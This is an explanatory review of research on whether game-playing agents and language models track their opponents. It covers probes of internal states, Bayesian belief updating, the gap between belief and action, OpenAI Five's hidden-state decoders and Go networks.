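*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) trains a network to predict a partner's predefined intentions in Overcooked, such as picking up an onion from the pile. The game environment provides the training labels.

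These gains do not show that an ordinary agent develops such a model, because the added networks learn from true counts, other players' histories or labelled intentions, which an ordinary agent does not receive. If anything, a large gain suggests that the ordinary agent had not learned the same information as well on its own, or was not using it. The gain can also be unrelated to opponents, since an extra prediction task may make training more reliable.

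### When a prediction of the opponent's goal helps

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027), released in October 2026, separates these effects. Two players compete for food on an 11 × 11 grid, and each sees only nearby squares. Petran and Edelkamp added a network that uses up to 50 past observations to produce a heat map of where the opponent is probably heading. They labeled its training data in hindsight, so if the opponent later reached a piece of food, that food counted as the opponent's goal in the preceding steps. The learner received the heat map as an extra input, while a baseline agent had the same design but no heat map.

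After training, the researchers blanked the heat map to see how much the learner depended on it. The table shows the learner's average advantage over the baseline, in pieces of food, on a map with seven pieces. The baseline trained well when it learned from rewards over three steps, but often badly when it learned from one step at a time.

| Baseline training | Opponent | Vision | Advantage with heat map | Advantage with it blanked |
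|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-step | same as in training | 2 squares | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Three-step | same as in training | 5 squares | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Three-step | unfamiliar food-seeker | 2 squares | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| Three-step | tracker | 2 squares | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| One-step | same as in training | 5 squares | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| One-step | tracker | 5 squares | +1.13 | +0.87 |

With three-step training, blanking the heat map removed the advantage in five of the six conditions tested, so the learner was relying on the heat map. With one-step training, much of the advantage remained after blanking, so most of it came from more stable training and not from predicting the opponent during play. The tracker is an opponent that sees the whole map and tries to take the food nearest the learner. Predicting the tracker's goal adds little because the learner already knows its own position.

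Petran and Edelkamp did only three training runs per condition. The baseline also never saw the history that the heat map summarises, so some of the benefit may come from remembering past observations rather than from inferring a goal. Blanking an input also puts the learner in a situation it never met in training. A more specific test would move the heat map's peak to a different piece of food and check whether the learner changes its own target accordingly.

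In their preliminary runs, a heat-map network that started untrained produced noise at first, and the learner came to ignore its output and rarely recovered. An agent can therefore fail to use predictions of its opponent's goal even when they are part of its input, so it is less safe to assume that agents develop and use such predictions without help.

### Comparing an agent with players whose models are known

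Researchers can find out what an agent has learned about its opponents by comparing it with players whose knowledge they control. In *InfoChess*, Murphy (2026) designed a chess-like game without captures for this purpose. Each side has 25 turns. On each turn, a player moves a piece and then its king, and assigns probabilities to the squares where the hidden enemy king might be. The player's score for the turn is the probability it gave to the correct square.

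The simplest serious player moves its pieces to reveal as many new squares as possible and moves its king at random. Murphy added two learned models to this player, separately and together. Adding a model of where the enemy king is raised the player's score. When the player instead used a model of which squares the opponent can see to hide its king, the opponent's score fell. The strongest of these hand-written players used both models.

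An agent trained by reinforcement learning beat all the hand-written players, but this doesn't show that it developed an opponent model. Murphy gave it a ready-made belief network and kept that network fixed, so the agent learned only how to choose moves. About 70 per cent of its training games were against the hand-written players, so it had many chances to learn habits that work against them.

The belief network's predictions became less accurate late in games against this agent, and Murphy suggests that the agent moves contrary to what the network expects. But the network learned from games in which both kings moved at random, so a king that follows almost any consistent pattern could mislead it. The agent could have found such a pattern by trial and error, without representing what its opponent believes.

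The hand-written players would also allow a more direct test, similar to the two-gate test. Because their rules are known, a researcher can calculate the chance of each possible next move. The researcher could then find pairs of games in which the agent sees the same board, but earlier moves show that one opponent hides its king and the other moves it at random. If the agent chose different moves in the two games, it would have retained some information about its opponent. If it also responded appropriately to a new player that hides its king differently, it would be less likely to be relying on a habit learned against the familiar players.

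## Do language models track their opponents when they play?

A language model's internal state often contains a better estimate of an opponent's strategy or cards than the model gives when asked, but the estimate has only a weak effect on its moves. Models can also win more often without predicting their opponents well. These findings come from simple text-based games whose prompts contain the rules and every earlier move, so a model doesn't have to carry anything over between turns. Most of the models also had no training on these particular games, unlike Kamel and colleagues' poker network, which learned only from poker hands.

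### Three games with hidden information

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, three models whose internal states anyone can inspect. The models played three games:

- In a repeated matrix game, two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt gives the points for each combination. The opponent chooses A with a fixed probability that the model has to work out.
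- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three players each receive one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins.
- In The Chameleon, four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret one, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to blend in. Each player gives a one-word clue, then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

The researchers trained linear probes on each model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it chose a move. They also asked each model the same questions in words. The probes were more accurate than the models' answers for the opponent's strategy, the opponent's card, the chameleon's identity and the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. The models' answers were better only for the secret word. For that word, the researchers measured how closely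 the model's internal state matched its representation of each word, instead of training a probe.

Comparing the probes with the models' answers shows that the models' internal states contain information that their answers leave out. This doesn't mean that the models were concealing it, because a probe for the opponent's strategy learned from about 2,600 games labeled with the correct answers, while the model had to answer without any such examples.

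### Strategy and type

As noted earlier, a linear baseline trained on the raw input predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did, but stayed near chance when predicting the opponent's type. The strategy is easy to predict because the share of A's among the opponent's past moves is a good estimate of it.

The prompt describes two possible types of opponent. In one example, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 plays it with probability 0.63. If the opponent has played A in five of eight rounds, Bayes' rule gives type 2 a probability of 0.887. If the two descriptions are swapped, the same moves give type 2 a probability of only 0.113. A weighted sum can't identify the type in both cases, because it has to count each A either for type 2 or against it, whatever the descriptions say. The probe's success therefore suggests that the model had already compared the moves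 with the descriptions. Sobotka and colleagues don't report probing an untrained network, which would test whether random processing could have made the type readable.

The probes did worse as the inference became harder. For the two larger models, the probes identified the type with over 75 per cent accuracy when each type had a single strategy. Accuracy fell below 65 per cent when each type had different strategies for "red" and "blue" rounds. It was sometimes close to chance when the prompt gave only the two types' payoffs and the model had to derive their strategies. A nonlinear probe showed the same decline, so the limits of linear probes don't fully explain it.

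Yet the larger models played best in the condition with only payoffs. In a version of the experiment that included the payoffs in every condition, Llama chose the best reply to the opponent's true type 94 per cent of the time with payoffs alone, and Qwen 86 per cent. Both did worse when the prompt also described each type's strategy. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models may have acted directly on the past moves and the payoffs, without representing the type. If so, they played well without the internal model of the opponent that one might infer from their play.

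### First and latest moves

The researchers also tested which of the opponent's past moves they could recover from Llama's internal state in round 15. A probe learned to read the first and latest moves fastest, needing about 20 passes through its training data to read them almost perfectly. Moves from the middle rounds took longest.

This pattern shows which moves are easiest to read at the moment of choosing. It isn't evidence that the model forgot the middle of the game, since every move is in the prompt, and it doesn't show how much each move influences the model's choice. Sobotka and colleagues think an opponent could exploit the pattern by cooperating at the start and the end and cheating in between, but they didn't test one that did.

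### Do beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires?

A model might have a fairly accurate belief about its opponent but respond badly to new evidence. To measure this, Sobotka and colleagues adapted the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient, which Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, had introduced for statements in ordinary text. It compares two changes after each of the opponent's moves:

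observed change = ln(*b*_*t*(1) / *b*_*t*(2)) − ln(*b*_*t*−1(1) / *b*_*t*−1(2))

expected change = ln(π_1(*a*_*t*) / π_2(*a*_*t*))

Here *b*_*t*(1) is the probability the model gives to type 1 after round *t*, according to the probe or the model's own answer, and π_1(*a*_*t*) is the probability that type 1 would make the move *a*_*t*. The expected change is the amount each move adds to the running sum in the two-type example at the start of this report. The coefficient is the correlation between observed and expected changes across many games. A value of 1 means a perfect positive linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

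A model can have a high correlation coefficient even if its changes are the wrong size. In the two-type example, an A should raise the probability of type 1 from 0.5 to 0.667, a change of 0.693 in log-odds. A model that raises it only to 0.6 makes a change of 0.405, or 58 per cent of the right amount. If all its changes were 58 per cent of the right amount, its coefficient would still be 1. Researchers therefore also report the slope of the line relating observed to expected changes, which would be 0.58 for this model and 1 for an ideal one.

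In the matrix games, the probed beliefs began with a slope of about 1 and a much higher coefficient than the stated beliefs. By round 10, the coefficient had fallen below half its initial value and the slope had dropped below 1. Llama's beliefs mostly kept moving in the right direction, but by too little. In poker and The Chameleon, the coefficient halved by the third turn.

One possible cause, which the study doesn't test, is that the models track the share of A's instead of adding up the evidence. If the opponent has played A in two of three rounds and plays it again, the share rises from 0.667 to 0.75. After ten A's in 15 rounds, another A raises it only from 0.667 to 0.688. Bayes' rule adds the same amount to the running sum of evidence both times. A belief based on the share would therefore change less with each move, and the smaller changes would be harder to distinguish from noise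 in the probe.

Language models also underreact to evidence outside games. Imran and colleagues tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters on questions such as how learning that someone likes "social observers" affects the probability that their favourite author is Jane Austen. Larger models had higher coefficients, but all of them changed their probabilities too little. The slopes reported for the smallest and largest models in five families ranged from 0.30 to 0.48.

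### The gap between belief and action

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the models act on these beliefs by adding the probe's directions to the models' internal state. In the matrix games, they pushed the model towards believing that its opponent was using a different strategy, then compared its move probabilities with those it produced when it actually faced such an opponent. The push brought the two sets of probabilities closer in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. In poker, pushing gpt-oss towards believing that its opponent held a stronger card did no better than chance.

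The 70 per cent result is some evidence that the models use the information, although the researchers didn't compare it with the effect of random pushes of the same size. The failure in poker is harder to interpret because the Sokoban experiments showed that the direction that best predicts a fact isn't always the one the network uses.

The researchers therefore also measured the gap without changing the internal state. They used the probe to decode the opponent's strategy, calculated the move that would earn the most against that decoded strategy, and compared its payoff with what the model earned. The calculated move did better in about 95 per cent of games.

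That figure makes Llama's play look worse than it was, because the researchers compared the calculated move with the model's full set of move probabilities. A model that chose the best move 99 per cent of the time would still count as doing worse. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama achieved only 34.4 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, and replying to the decoded belief would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap to perfect play. If random play earned 5 points per round and perfect play 6, Llama would earn 5.34 and the calculated reply 5.98.

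Some of this loss comes from failing to compare the payoffs, rather than from failing to use beliefs about the opponent. The payoffs were random numbers, so in about half of all games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the researchers' sample prompt, choosing B earns 9.6 points instead of 4.2 if the opponent plays A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the opponent plays B. A better belief about the opponent wouldn't help a model that chooses A there.

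Part of the problem is a preference for certain letters. When the best reply to the decoded belief was A, Llama often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The preference for A remained when the researchers listed B first. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt partly corrected this bias and strongly affected the models' moves, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

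Sobotka and colleagues conclude that accurate information is available when the model chooses but doesn't reliably determine the choice. By Harding's criteria, the internal states clearly carry information about the opponent, but the evidence that the models use it is much weaker. This is the same gap that Riemer and colleagues found between predicting an opponent and adapting to one, except that here the prediction comes from the model's internal states.

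### Opponents whose beliefs are known

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) approached the question from the opponent's side, using a version of hide-and-seek. In each of a match's 50 rounds, two players choose one of two places at the same time. The seeker gains a point if the choices match and loses one if they don't, and the hider's score is the reverse.

The opponents are programs, some of which model the other player. The simplest of these learns how often the other player chooses each place. A first-order program assumes the other player learns in this way, and a second-order program allows for a player who models such a learner. The researchers can read these programs' calculations, so in every round they know what the opponent expects the language model to do and how likely the opponent is to choose each place. Both are hidden in a game against a person.

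They could therefore score three things separately:

- the model's payoff
- its forecast of the opponent's next choice
- its report of what the opponent expects it to do

Win rates reflect all of these, along with luck and habits that happen to work. Suppose the opponent will choose the left place with probability 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.51 and one that forecasts 0.99 will both go left and earn the same payoff. But the second forecast has a squared error of 0.194, while always guessing 0.5 would give an error of only 0.0025. In a game with two choices, a model can therefore play perfectly even when its forecasts are less accurate than a constant guess of 0.5.

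A model can also win without observing its opponent. One of the programs repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss. A player who alternates between the two places beats it in every round after the first, as either hider or seeker. Qwen2.5-72B, with no training on the game, scored 48 points against this program in all 20 matches of one condition, by winning 49 rounds and losing one. Alternating would produce that score. Against the second-order program, which can learn such a pattern, the model lost 13.0 points per match as seeker and 16.1 as hider.

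### Better play without better forecasts

Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on recorded games in which each position was paired with the right move. Its average payoff against the second-order program rose from −13.5 to +2.3 as seeker. As hider, its average payoff rose by 13.2 points to −1.2, still a slight loss.

The gain as seeker means that the model won 52.3 per cent of rounds, up from 36.5 per cent. A player who tosses a coin breaks even against any opponent in this game, so most of the improvement could have come from the model becoming less predictable, without learning anything about its opponent.

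The researchers tested forecasts and belief reports on a related version of the model, which had also learned to name the opponent's strategy and next move, and whose play had improved in both roles too. The table gives the mean squared error for this version, for other models in the study, and for always guessing 0.5 on the same rounds.

| Model | What it estimates | Error | Error of guessing 0.5 |
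|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | opponent's next choice | 0.168 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on moves | opponent's next choice | 0.131 | 0.052 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on moves | opponent's belief | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B trained on probabilities, told the opponent's type | opponent's next choice | 0.010 | 0.059 |
| GPT-5.4 | opponent's belief | 0.027 | 0.013 |

Training on moves made the forecasts somewhat better, but they were still much worse than a constant guess. The researchers took these forecasts from the probabilities the model gave to the digits 0 and 1, so overconfidence could account for some of the error. Overconfidence can't be the only problem, because within matches the forecasts tended to fall when the true probability rose. The test used only six recorded matches of ten rounds each.

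Training directly on the opponent's probabilities worked far better, as long as the prompt included the opponent's type and settings. In a later set of matches, removing this description raised the error from 0.012 to 0.052. Further training with the description removed from half the examples reduced the error on games without it by 32 per cent, compared with the same amount of training with the description in every example. Forecasts improved for the first- and second-order programs but got worse for the simplest learner. So the model can learn to infer some of what it needs from past moves, but a low error when it has the description is weak evidence that it does this well.

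A consistent explanation is not a reliable sign of tracking either. Before training, one version of Qwen2.5-7B, playing as the seeker, always made the move it had named as best, but that move was the right reply to its own prediction of the opponent in only 394 of 1,000 decisions. After a different kind of training, which rewarded both accurate forecasts and consistency, the stated steps agreed with one another over 99 per cent of the time, but the forecasts were still worse than guessing 0.5.

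### Giving GPT-5.4 the opponent's beliefs

Researchers cannot inspect GPT-5.4's internal state, so Xie and colleagues changed its input instead. At 54 decision points from six recorded matches, they gave the model either its own earlier estimate of what the opponent expected it to do or the opponent's true expectation. It chose the best action at 36 of the 54 points (66.7 per cent) when given its own estimate, and at 52 (96.3 per cent) when given the true expectation.

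As a control, the researchers also supplied beliefs taken from other matches. GPT-5.4 did significantly better with the true beliefs, so the content of the beliefs mattered, not just their presence in the prompt.

Once GPT-5.4 knows what its opponent expects, a simple rule is enough to choose a side, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. If a hider expects GPT-5.4 to look on the left, for example, the hider will probably hide on the right, so GPT-5.4 should look there. It is harder to work out from past moves what the opponent expects, and GPT-5.4's reports of this were less accurate than always guessing the same answer. Asking it to report the opponent's belief before making a forecast didn't reliably improve the forecast.

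When given the program's exact rules for updating its beliefs, however, GPT-5.4 computed the probability of the opponent's next choice to within 0.001 in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, GPT-5.4 had an error of 0.059, while a predictor trained specifically for this task had an error of 0.019 using the same observations. The predictor's extra training makes the comparison unequal, but the result shows that the past moves contained enough information for better forecasts, so GPT-5.4's errors weren't all due to unpredictable opponents.

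This experiment separates using a belief from inferring one, which a win rate cannot do. But it doesn't intervene on the model's internal state or show whether GPT-5.4 normally represents its opponent's beliefs when it plays.

### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do better on several of these tests. Sobotka and colleagues took the parts of their study that need only a model's answers and repeated them with three models. GPT-5.4 mini answered directly, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned first. The two reasoning models usually stated much more accurate beliefs and showed little of the preference for certain letters. Their Bayesian coherence still declined over the rounds, but more slowly.

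In games with two actions, GPT-5.4 mini's actions mostly fit its stated beliefs. Replying to those beliefs would have earned it more in only 8.5 per cent of these games. With a third action, the figure rose to 28.1 per cent, so success in the smallest games doesn't fully carry over to slightly larger ones. GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 date from early 2026, and stronger models have since replaced them.

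GPT-5 has shown the most impressive adaptation to opponents. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had language models and people play rock-paper-scissors against programs that each used one of three levels of reasoning about the other player. GPT-5 outscored people at every level. Its scores improved against the more sophisticated programs, while people's scores fell slightly.

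Sohail and colleagues then fitted a cognitive model to each player's choices to estimate what level of opponent the player was assuming. By this measure, GPT-5 identified its opponent's level more accurately than people did. But the researchers inferred these beliefs from behaviour and didn't measure anything inside GPT-5. Also, copies of GPT-5 that seemed to adapt correctly more often didn't score significantly higher.

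Another of their experiments also shows that a model's payoff can be a poor measure of how well it predicts its opponent. In a game where an employee decides whether to work and an employer decides whether to inspect, asking Gemini 2.0 Flash to predict the employer's move before choosing raised its average payoff from 14.2 to 22.4, even though its predictions were significantly worse than chance.

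Behaviour alone is just as ambiguous in games of cooperation. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated far more with generous partners than with extortionate ones, with average scores of 91.2 and 17.7. Simply copying the partner's last move could produce a similar difference, and the study didn't measure the models' beliefs.

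*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's beliefs and intended actions as it reasons in repeated games where players cooperate or defect. It compares what researchers can read from the model before and after it reasons. Reasoning helped the model turn its belief about the opponent into an action, whether or not the belief was correct. This held against opponents that always cooperated, moved at random, or cooperated until the first defection and then always defected.

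The exception was tit-for-tat, an opponent that copies the player's previous move. Against it, the action read out before any reasoning was better than the one the model chose after reasoning. This may be because the player's current move determines what tit-for-tat does in the next round, so the player can't treat the opponent's next move as given.

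## Does OpenAI Five's internal state foresee enemy attacks?

Small networks that read OpenAI Five's internal state can predict some enemy attacks before they succeed. The study did not test whether the visible situation alone would allow the same predictions, or whether the agent uses the information to defend itself.

### The agent and its decoders

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes start in opposite corners of a map, and each tries to destroy the main building in the other's base. Towers and other buildings stand in the way. A team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings, so enemies can approach unseen. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI Five chooses an action every 0.133 seconds. Berner and colleagues explain that five copies of the same network control the five heroes. The copies receive nearly identical observations, but each has its own recurrent state.

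Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, tested whether this state contains information about the future. They trained small nonlinear probes, which they call hidden state decoders, to predict:

- which enemy buildings the hero will help to destroy
- which of its own team's buildings the enemy will destroy
- where on the map the hero will go
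- the hero's future rewards from kills and penalties from deaths

Other decoders predicted which team would win and how each hero's wealth would rank within its team. The designers prevented all the decoders except the win decoder from influencing the agent's training, so the others work like ordinary probes. The win decoder slightly influenced what the network learned, so the agent's state may contain information about winning partly because the designers trained it to.

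### How to label a distant event

A decoder needs correct answers to learn from, but the agent's training data arrived in slices of 256 steps, or 34 seconds. Waiting for complete games would have slowed training. If a tower falls 60 seconds after a slice begins, that slice doesn't include the fall.

Raiman and colleagues solved this with a label that shrinks the further away the event is:

*y*_*t* = max(γ · *y*_(*t*+1), *x*_*t*)

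Here *x*_*t* is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. Each step further back from the event multiplies the label by γ.

| Time until the event | Steps | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 225 | 0.78 |
| 60 seconds | 450 | 0.61 |
| 90 seconds | 675 | 0.47 |
| 120 seconds | 900 | 0.37 |

When a slice ends before the event, the decoder's own prediction at the end of the slice replaces the missing label. Suppose a tower will fall 60 seconds after the start of a 34-second slice. At the end of the slice, the event is 194 steps away, so a good decoder should output about 0.81. Multiplying this by γ once for each of the slice's 256 steps gives 0.61, the correct label for the start of the slice. The decoder first learns to recognise the last seconds before an event, using slices that contain one. Its predictions then provide labels for earlier slices, so it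 gradually learns to predict events further ahead. Reinforcement learning uses the same method to estimate distant rewards.

Taking the maximum means only the nearest event counts. If towers will fall in 30 and 60 seconds, the label is 0.78. For rewards, which can add up, Raiman and colleagues used a discounted sum instead.

The decoder's output combines how likely an event is with how soon it will happen. An output of 0.47 could mean that a tower will certainly fall in 90 seconds, or that it has a 60 per cent chance of falling in 30 seconds. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading these outputs as probabilities.

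### What the decoders predicted

Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games, using versions of the agent from different points in training. They turned each output into a yes-or-no prediction with a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games. Predictions of the team's own objectives were best around version 10,000. Predictions of enemy objectives kept improving until the end of training, at version 56,000.

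In self-play, the attackers' networks choose which building to destroy, while the defenders' networks have to predict the attack from partial information, so it makes sense that the defenders' predictions took longer to improve. But the enemy also changed during training. If the researchers tested each version on its own games, later attacks may simply have been more regular and easier to predict.

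Raiman and colleagues conclude that the agent plans objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead. They measured this by recording when a decoder first correctly predicted each event. This method can overstate foresight if the prediction doesn't have to persist. A decoder that predicted an attack at random 5 per cent of the time, checked every ten seconds, would predict 37 per cent of attacks at least once in the 90 seconds before they happened. False predictions lower the separate accuracy scores, but those scores don't show how long a correct prediction lasted.

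The clearest examples are of the agent's own attacks in the two games against the world champions, OG. In the first game, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to destroy them. In the second, they predicted an attack on a tower near the enemy base but stopped when an enemy hero came to defend it. This is consistent with the agent making a plan and revising it as the situation changes.

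The decoders also predicted deaths. In one sequence, the predicted chance of death rose sharply as several enemies chased a hero, then fell as the hero narrowly escaped. Raiman and colleagues interpret the fall as a sign of an evasive manoeuvre and call the predictions anticipatory. But a simple measure of danger would also rise as enemies closed in and fall as the hero got away. The sequence also doesn't show that the hero fled because of the prediction.

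Another episode from the first game suggests a limit to the agent's foresight. About five minutes in, OG killed three of the agent's heroes in quick succession, and the predicted chance of winning dropped. If the agent's state had already indicated that these heroes would die, the prediction should have fallen before the deaths. But the agent may not have been able to foresee the attack from what it could observe, and the predicted chance of winning is only indirect evidence of what its state represents.

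### Predicting an attack and anticipating it

A decoder predicts an attack if it can tell from the agent's state that a building is likely to fall. But for the agent to anticipate the attack, its state must represent what the enemy is about to do. A decoder could succeed in at least three ways without the agent anticipating anything.

The internal state may encode present danger. A damaged tower with enemy units around it is likely to fall, whatever the enemy plans. The agent's input contains many such signs, including whether a unit is attacking the hero and when an incoming projectile will hit. When an enemy hero disappears into the fog, the software keeps supplying the last observation of it, so the agent doesn't have to remember where it last saw that hero.

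The enemy is also a copy of the agent, so the state may reflect only what the agent would do in the enemy's position, as in the earlier self-play example. The OG games had human opponents, but the published examples from those games include no predictions of attacks on the agent's buildings.

Finally, the agent's own next moves may cause the attack. Suppose the team is about to leave a tower undefended in 30 per cent of situations, and the enemy destroys the tower within a minute in half of those situations but in only 10 per cent of the others. A decoder that detected only the team's decision to leave would predict 68 per cent of the tower's losses, and half of its alarms would be correct, even though it detected nothing about the enemy's plan. Similarly, a hero that is about to charge into a fight is more likely to die, so a decoder could predict some deaths from the agent's plan alone.

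The labels could also lead researchers to underestimate the agent's foresight, because they record only attacks that succeed. If the agent foresees 100 attacks and repels 80, only 20 buildings fall. A decoder that correctly reported all 100 attacks would be penalized in training for 80 apparent false alarms, so it would learn to report only the attacks that the agent will fail to stop. An agent with excellent foresight may repel most attacks, leaving few for the decoder to detect. To study anticipation, researchers would need to label the start of each attack, including those that the defenders repel.

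### How much can the visible situation predict?

Raiman and colleagues report no raw-input baseline, but other studies show how much a network can predict from game data without access to any agent's internal state. In *Time to Die* (2019), Katona, Spick and colleagues trained a network on professional and semi-professional Dota 2 matches to predict which heroes would die within five seconds. Only about 1 per cent of the test cases were followed by a death. At one threshold, the network flagged 72.5 per cent of these cases, and 37.7 per cent of all the cases it flagged were followed by a death.

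Most of this performance came from a few simple facts. The network scored 0.50 on average precision, a measure that combines results across all thresholds, when it had only each hero's health, gold, position and distance from other heroes and towers. It scored 0.54 with 287 facts per hero. When Katona and colleagues replayed one match, they found an encounter between heroes at every spike in the predictions. A network with no access to a player's plans can therefore produce the kind of pattern seen in OpenAI Five's escape.

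Deaths quickly become harder to predict the further ahead they are. In preliminary tests by Katona and colleagues, precision dropped drastically as they extended the prediction window to 20 seconds. In *Predicting Events in MOBA Games*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) found a similar decline in Honor of Kings, a game of the same type. They also predicted which team would kill the Tyrant, a powerful monster that both teams compete for. The table shows the accuracy of their best network.

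| Time before the event | Which team kills the Tyrant | Which of ten heroes dies next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 94.4% | 37.0% |
| 5 seconds | 93.4% | 31.9% |
| 10 seconds | 91.6% | 22.8% |
| 20 seconds | 84.1% | 14.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 10% |

Large team objectives are therefore much more predictable than individual deaths, and a baseline might do well on the events for which the OpenAI Five decoders looked most impressive. Yang and colleagues used only the last five seconds of data and found no clear benefit from a longer history. But their task was easier in one way, because one of the teams was always about to kill the Tyrant and the network only had to predict which. Both studies used information from the whole map, including what each team couldn't see. Neither can replace a baseline trained on OpenAI Five's own observations.

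The strength of the baseline also matters. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) predicted whether a Sokoban agent would step on a randomly chosen square within five moves. For two agents without a built-in world model, adding the network's activations to the current board and action didn't improve the predictions. One of these agents had the same type of network as the Sokoban agent in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, where probes decoded the agent's plans much better from its activations than from the board. The two studies predicted different things, but they also used very different baselines. The planning study used small linear probes on part of the board, while Chung and colleagues used a large network that took the whole board as input.

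A good baseline for OpenAI Five would be at least as flexible as the decoders. As with other agents that have recurrent memory, one version should predict attacks from only the current input, about 16,000 numbers, and another from the full history of observations. If the first version predicted attacks as well as the decoders did, the current input would be enough to explain the decoders' success. If the decoders did better than both versions, the agent's own processing probably made attacks easier to predict.

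Even that wouldn't rule out the agent's own moves as the explanation. The researchers could compare situations where the agent's team is about to make the same moves but the enemy attacks in only some. They could also score the decoders only on attacks by enemies still out of sight.

### Does the agent act on the prediction?

Raiman and colleagues report no intervention either. This matters because training could put information about attacks in the agent's state even if that information has no effect on the agent's moves. During training, the network also estimates its future reward from a weighted sum of the same recurrent state that determines its actions. A hero loses 1 point for dying. Destroying an outer tower gives each hero on the attacking team 2.25 points, and the reward system subtracts the attackers' average reward from the defenders'. Learning to estimate future reward therefore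 encourages the network to represent coming deaths and lost towers, but the agent doesn't need this estimate to choose a move.

Since each of the five heroes has a separate recurrent state, a researcher could alter one hero's state until the decoder predicted an enemy attack on the bottom tower, and leave the other four unchanged. If that hero went back to defend the tower while its teammates carried on, it would be acting on the altered information. Making the decoder predict an attack on the top tower should send the hero there instead, and random changes of the same size shouldn't send it to either tower. The researcher might have to repeat the edit at every step, since new observations would contradict it. If the edit failed, the researcher could then replace the hero's entire recurrent state with its state from a closely matched game in which an attack was coming.

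### The public matches

After the OG games, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April 2019. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one agent and wanted to find out whether they could also beat OpenAI Five. The agent won 99.4 per cent of its 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams, losing 42 games to 29 teams.

The agent's win record includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, some right after the teams chose their heroes. The agent won 99.0 per cent of the remaining games. Most teams had little opportunity to find a weakness, since they played only 2.3 games on average.

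Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team beat OpenAI Five ten times and three others beat it three times in a row. If every team had the same 0.6 per cent chance of winning each game, even one run of three wins would be very unlikely in the whole event. These teams may have found a strategy that the agent couldn't handle, or they may just have been much better than the rest, but the totals don't show which.

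OpenAI Five's wins reveal little about whether it foresees attacks, because it can win by fighting well, coordinating its heroes or attacking so often that it rarely has to defend. It reacts to new information in 217 milliseconds on average and receives at once everything its team can see, whereas human players have to look around the map. It also moves its heroes across the map more often than people do. With these advantages, it could defend many buildings by responding only once the attackers are visible.

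Recordings of games against people would allow a better test. Researchers could find attacks that began out of the agent's sight and check whether its heroes moved to defend the right building before any attacker appeared. They would have to compare these moments with similar ones in which no attack followed, because a hero that often returns to its base will sometimes arrive in time by chance.

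## Do chess and Go networks represent threats and the opponent's replies?

Chess and Go networks represent some threats on the current board. At least one chess network also works out some of its own later moves before it chooses its next move, but there is much less evidence that it uses the opponent's reply. Players of both games can see the whole board, so these studies don't test whether an agent remembers past events.

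Recognising a threat can take much less computation than working out the opponent's reply. In Go, two players place stones on a grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A group with no liberties is captured and removed from the board. A group with one liberty is in "atari", so the opponent can capture it on the next move. A network can detect atari just by counting liberties on the current board. Working out the opponent's reply requires a form of look-ahead, because the network has to determine what the opponent would do in a position that hasn't occurred yet, such as the one after a sacrifice.

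### Threats on the current board

Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, tested whether Go networks represent the concepts that human players talk about. They collected 9,524 games in which volunteer reviewers had commented on individual moves. They then trained linear probes to predict, from a network's activations, whether the comment on a position contained a given Go term. They probed two networks, one trained to imitate 228,000 recorded games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement learning. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

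| What the probe predicts | Imitation network | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions "atari" | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Comment mentions a Go term (average of 30) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Board contains a pattern, according to program code (average of 4) | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The probes had to predict what a reviewer chose to mention, not just what was on the board. Reviewers often leave an obvious atari unmentioned, and they also discuss things that never happened in the game. The modest score for "atari" therefore doesn't mean that the networks represent it poorly.

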